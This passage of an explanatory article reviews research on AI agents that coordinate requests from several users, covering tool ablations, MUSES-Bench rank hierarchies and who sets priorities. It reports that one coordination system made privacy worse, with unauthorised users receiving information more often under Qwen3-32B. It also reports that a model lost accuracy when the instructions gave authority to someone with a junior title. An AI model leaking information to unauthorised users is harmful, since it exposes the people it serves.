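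The record and search tools seem to matter more than the graph. Without them, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 72.4% to 67.1%, while removing the order of tasks lowered it only to 71.1%. The system can also make privacy worse. With Qwen3-32B, the share of unauthorised users who got nothing fell from 64.3% to 47.5%. Each additional user still lowered success at arranging meetings by 1.7 points with the system and 4.6 points without it. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models, which may gain less.

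### Who sets the priorities?

All these central agents rely on somebody's idea of what matters most. In the token experiment, the researchers assigned each job a value. They later rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order, and the coordinator won nearly as many scenarios as before. The result therefore hardly depended on the exact values, but it did depend on the order, which the users hadn't agreed on. In the release scenarios, a release manager set the order.

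MUSES-Bench gives each user a rank, with chief executives near the top and interns at the bottom. Yang and colleagues warn against copying this in real use because it could strengthen existing power inequalities. They think authority should depend on explicit policies about things like ownership and delegation, and that people should be able to contest an agent's decision. Models may also have their own assumptions about rank. When the instructions gave the most authority to someone with a junior title, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, though three other models were unaffected.

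A coordinator could satisfy both Ana's and Ben's sorting requests without knowing whether Ana is Ben's manager. But if one asked for Rust and the other for TypeScript, it would need a rule for whose request takes priority, such as following the manager's.
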